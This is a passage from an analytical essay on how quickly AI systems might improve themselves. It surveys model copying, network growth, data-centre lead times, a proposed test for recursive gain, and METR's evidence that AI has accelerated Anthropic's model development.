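The copies also need hardware. If each one used eight chips, 10,000 copies would need 80,000. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, so the computers that trained a leading model could run 10,000 copies of it once training ended, but they couldn't also train its successor at full speed. A company has to divide its chips among training, experiments and running its models, much as a child's body has to divide its energy between brain and growth.

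The copies would also all start out the same, whereas ten thousand people would know different things. The developer could give each copy an extra week of training in its own speciality. With enough chips, all the copies could train at once, and the whole group would be ready after 14 weeks.

### Enlarging a trained network

Making a trained network larger is harder than giving it better tools or more computing time, because its existing weights work together and the new ones are untrained.

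Developers can begin by making the larger network behave exactly like the old one. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) explains that they duplicate existing artificial neurons and divide the weights on their outputs to compensate. For example, a neuron with an output of 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.6 contributes 2.4 to the next layer. Two copies, each with a weight of 0.3, contribute 1.2 each, so the total is the same. The wider network is therefore no more capable than the old one until further training makes the copies do different things.

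Developers can also add layers. *UpLoop* (2026) describes a method that starts with a quarter of the final number of layers. For a 32-layer model, it first trains 8 layers, then stacks two copies of them to make 16. After more training, it keeps the first four and last four layers and makes three copies of the middle eight, for a total of 32. All the layers then continue to train separately.

*Growing Transformers* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found that growing a network by adding layers during training took less computation than training the full-size model from the start. Growth therefore plays almost the opposite role in machines from its role in children. A developer can skip it, but may choose it because a small network needs less computation in the early stages.

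The method also works on large existing models. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) describes how a team enlarged Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model to improve its Korean. They added layers and widened the existing ones. They first masked the new neurons so they wouldn't disturb what the model could already do, then trained the larger model further.

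There are several limits on how much time this saves:

- **More training.** *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) points out that most methods still need a relatively large amount of training text, which keeps the total cost high.
- **Uncertain starting points.** *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) found that the larger network that best preserves the old answers isn't always the one that learns best. Developers may have to train several candidates for a while before they can choose.
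- **Diminishing gains.** The title of *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* gives its main warning, that the benefit of reuse levels off when the original model has already had a great deal of training. This matters for self-improvement, because a company's best model has usually had exactly that.

A child's brain adds and removes connections for years while the child goes on walking and talking. If developers could enlarge an artificial neural network as smoothly, each new model could start with everything the previous one had learned and might not need to be retrained from scratch.

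### Chips, electricity and buildings

Machines do depend on the slow growth of the hardware they run on. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long companies have to wait for different amounts of computing power.

| What the company needs | Estimated wait |
|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand rented chips | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | About 6 months |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1 to 2 years |
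| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A very large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

All these waits are much shorter than a human upbringing. The longest lasts about as long as a child's brain takes to reach its peak energy use. Money and effort can also shorten some of them far more than they could shorten a childhood. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

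The largest data centres take longer to build. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five were due to reach one gigawatt in 2026, the output of a large nuclear power plant. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, sites of this size take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI counts from when workers visibly begin to clear the land or build, so earlier planning adds to that time.

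The shortest time in that range was a projection for xAI's Colossus 2, which was due to reach a gigawatt in February 2026 after 12 months of construction. That September, Epoch AI ranked it first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. If both figures measure power in the same way, the project expected to be fastest had still not reached a gigawatt after at least a year and a half.

Electricity is a large part of the difficulty. At its peak, a child's brain uses 146 grams of glucose a day in girls and 167 in boys, according to estimates cited by Aronoff and colleagues. That is 26 to 30 watts, so a gigawatt could power more than 30 million such brains. Many companies use natural gas to avoid long waits for power, partly because, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes, gas plants are fairly quick to build.

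Every child has to grow a new brain, but a data centre can train one model after another. A site that took three years to build could host 12 three-month training runs in the next three. Companies can also start building the next site before they finish the last, so new computing power can arrive every year even if each site takes more than a year to build.

Construction therefore delays self-improvement only when the next step needs more computing power than the company already has, which could happen often. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes nearly three years. It expected the wait for new hardware to lengthen by about a year with each tenfold increase, because larger projects need new power plants and eventually new chip factories. If every new generation of AI required ten times as much hardware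 as the last, construction would take far longer than a three-month training run.

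## What the record of AI-assisted AI research shows

Chips, code and training runs each affect one part of the self-improvement loop. By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work at the companies that develop them, so there is now some evidence of how fast the whole loop runs. That evidence is easy to misread, because a company can have AI write nearly all its code and still take as long as before to produce a better model.

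### A test for recursive gain

Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a way to tell whether a system is really getting better at improving itself. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets two conditions for what he calls positive recursive gain:

1. The system helps to produce its successor, so that changing some part of the system would have changed how the successor came about.
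2. The successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer would need, or a larger improvement with the same resources.

He speaks of recursive self-improvement only when this happens generation after generation.

The word "comparable" matters because a new model can easily help reproduce a level already reached. Suppose a model that scores 100 on some scale helps build one that scores 110. The new model could probably help people build another 110 with very little work, but that wouldn't count. It has to help build a better model, say one that scores 120, with less work than its predecessor needed to get from 100 to 110.

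Sunehag gives a small example that passes. A program searches an unsorted catalogue for words made of ones and zeros. It divides the entries by their first digit, then their second, and so on, and keeps both groups each time. Later searches can start from a group that an earlier search set aside, so each round takes less work than the last. If the first round takes 1,000 steps and the improvements stay the same size, there can be at most 999 reductions. After that, the improvements have to get larger.

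The test measures work, not calendar time. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement requires more work, if enough extra people or machines are working on it. He also counts human and machine work separately. If the two can overlap completely, whichever takes longer sets the minimum time.

For example, suppose a new model needs 60 days of work from a company's researchers and 20 days from its computers, so it takes at least 60 days. AI agents then cut the researchers' share to 15 days but raise the computers' share to 30. The minimum halves to 30 days, although the computers do 50 per cent more work. The company now needs less human effort but more computation for its next improvement, so whether it passes the test depends on how it weighs the two.

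An outsider applying the test to a real company would need to know the human hours and computation behind several successive models, and that information is not public. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated, how much computing they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-produced ideas. The public record consists mostly of indirect measures.

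### How long a generation takes

Release dates are the easiest of these to find. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, with versions 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in between. The average interval depends on which versions count as new generations.

| What counts as a generation | Models | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | All eight | 2.3 months |
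| Whole and half numbers | Opus 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 | 5.3 months |
| Whole numbers | Opus 4 and 5 | 14 months |

All three intervals are far shorter than a childhood, but the sixfold difference between the shortest and longest comes entirely from how Anthropic numbers its models. Anthropic may give a new number to a model trained from scratch or to an existing model that it has trained further. The number also doesn't show how much the model improved.

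Release dates are a poor guide to when a model starts helping with research, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has provided some direct evidence of this. It spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR described three unreleased models, of which one had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

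Those dates are a month or two apart, which suggests a faster pace than most of the release dates do, but training runs can overlap. If each run took about three months, Davidson's estimate for a leading model, the last of the three would have started around when the first finished. The first model could have helped developers during the last one's training run, but it would have come too late to help with most of the planning.

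Several months seems a reasonable guess for a complete round of the loop, perhaps more. Nobody has published the dates that would settle it.

### How much of the work AI does

Companies have published more about how much of the work AI does. The table gives Anthropic's main figures and a reason to be cautious about each.

| Measure | Figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Writing code is only part of research |
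| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | It counts lines, whatever their quality |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| Staff's estimates of their output with AI, March 2026 | 4 times as much | People judged their own productivity |

These are large changes. Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before February 2025, and the share of research it led was below 1 per cent in February 2026. But CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a given task from a general instruction, with people still supervising it.

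Faster coding shortens only one stage of the research cycle. People still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and decide what the results mean. Anthropic expects that human code review could become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

Some of the extra code also goes toward work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer, because no one had planned to spend that time on those errors.

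### Whether researchers get more done

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what eight times as much code implies about research and concluded that coding agents had probably more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). A formula that economists often use to combine two kinds of work illustrates the reasoning. If coding has a third of the weight and everything else has two-thirds, eight times as much coding multiplies total output by the cube root of eight, which is two. A larger weight for coding would give a higher figure.

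This assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as the lines people wrote before 2025. If Claude takes three lines to do what an engineer did in one, most of the gain disappears. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

Surveys also suggest that AI makes a substantial difference. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. They expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's effect on their work before.

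Their caution comes from experiments in which METR timed software developers working with and without AI. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers used AI. Some of the same developers took part again later that year, and AI then seemed to make them faster.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
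| Returning developers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are compatible with no effect. They may also underestimate how much AI helps, because some developers and tasks dropped out of the experiment, and those may be the ones that AI helps most. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to find anyone willing to work without it for comparison. The participants were also open-source developers, not researchers at an AI company with access to its best models.

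*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay from spring 2026, estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This outside estimate is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and it falls between the results of the experiments and the surveys.

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought, and that METR also distinguished speeding up individual employees from speeding up the company as a whole.

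Weak surveys can mislead in either direction. Earlier in the year, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and advised Anthropic to survey more people and offer more detailed answer choices.

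### Public and private measures of progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tracks how fast the models themselves are improving, which none of the figures above shows. It combines many benchmarks into one score, estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The highest score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

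The best public models improved at a nearly steady rate during the year in which AI took over most of Anthropic's coding. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

METR reached a different conclusion in November. Using Anthropic's version of the index, it found that the scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

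This is closer to Anthropic's September statement than it looks. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. But the upper end of METR's interval would put AI's contribution well above a doubling. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

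There are several ways in which METR's finding could fit with Epoch AI's steady line.

**Unreleased models.** METR could see models that the public can't. Epoch AI tests whether progress has accelerated using different selections of models, such as those that beat every earlier release, or only the main numbered releases from the largest companies. None of these selections would include an unreleased model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that explanation out.

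Epoch AI's line follows whichever company is ahead, so it can miss a speedup at a company that is behind. If the leader gains 15 points a year and a rival 10 points behind speeds up to 25 points a year, the highest score keeps rising at 15 points a year until the rival catches up a year later. METR examined only Anthropic, so its result doesn't show that other companies also sped up.

AI may also be preventing a slowdown. If improvements are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed by now without AI's help, so steady progress could hide a large contribution from AI. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the same year without AI.

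METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on others. Progress may have been unusually slow during the period METR used for comparison, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

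Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said explaining the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to copy it. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

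METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models. Its report is the best evidence that AI has made a leading company's models improve faster. But it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has passed Sunehag's test, because the pace could double either because each improvement took less work or because machines did much more work on each one.

### Research without a ready-made score

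In the experiments on training code, AI did best when a computer could score each attempt, and the same seems to be true of larger research projects. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents investigated whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as when it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

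The agents designed all their own experiments, which is an advance on tuning someone else's program. They worked about 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week put in about 80, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents or the people learned more per hour. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

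In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work without such a score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

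The papers were unpublished, so the agents should not have been able to find the answers in their training data, and the judges knew the questions extremely well. But two papers are a very small sample, and an author may prefer their own approach. The result still fits the other evidence that AI has become much better at carrying out research than at deciding what would make it credible.

That gap may be narrowing. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only what had happened before that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. Anthropic's best model made the better choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had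 gone wrong, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, and the improvement over five months is more informative than either figure.

People also remain closely involved at OpenAI. In September 2026, the company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, a technology news site, more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. Because that figure covers only successes, it probably understates how often the agents would have failed on their own.

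An agent that needs help once in an eight-hour task can still save a researcher most of a day. But if it gets stuck at midnight, it may have to wait until morning. As long as agents need help this often, the pace of AI self-improvement will depend partly on human working hours, however fast the agents work in between.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A measured speed-up alone doesn't settle whether AI's help will grow quickly enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further improvements, because that depends on how AI's contribution changes as models improve. In July 2026, METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new paper that models this question.

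Some evidence suggests that AI's contribution is growing. METR concluded that it had increased over time, and estimates of Anthropic's acceleration have risen as new models have appeared. The estimate was at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, while METR's estimate, which included unreleased models, was 1.9. If the later models had only kept to the earlier trend, including them should not have raised the estimate. But the differences are small compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so they could easily be noise.

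METR also saw no evidence of a serious shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. Thezvi goes further and says that a simple extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that a trend seen in about a year of data from one company would continue through the stage at which AI would have to take over the judgements that people still make.

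The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026. He read the performance of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks as flat. If so, that seriously weakens the view that the feedback is already strong, since a loop can hardly accelerate unless each model is a better researcher than the last. But Naam was writing before METR's report and about a different company. He and METR could both be right if Anthropic's models had become more useful to its researchers while OpenAI's scores on these tasks stayed flat.

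Official assessments from late 2026 do not report AI improving itself without human involvement. Sarma and colleagues found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people decide which ideas and results to pursue. It adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

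Comparing several generations of models in the same way would provide stronger evidence. For each new model, a company could record the researchers' hours, the computation used by agents and experiments, and the calendar time from the model's first use in research to its successor's. It could also randomly assign teams either the newest model or the previous one, with the same computing budget, and compare their results. If the teams with the newer model repeatedly made larger improvements, that would be direct evidence of recursive gain.
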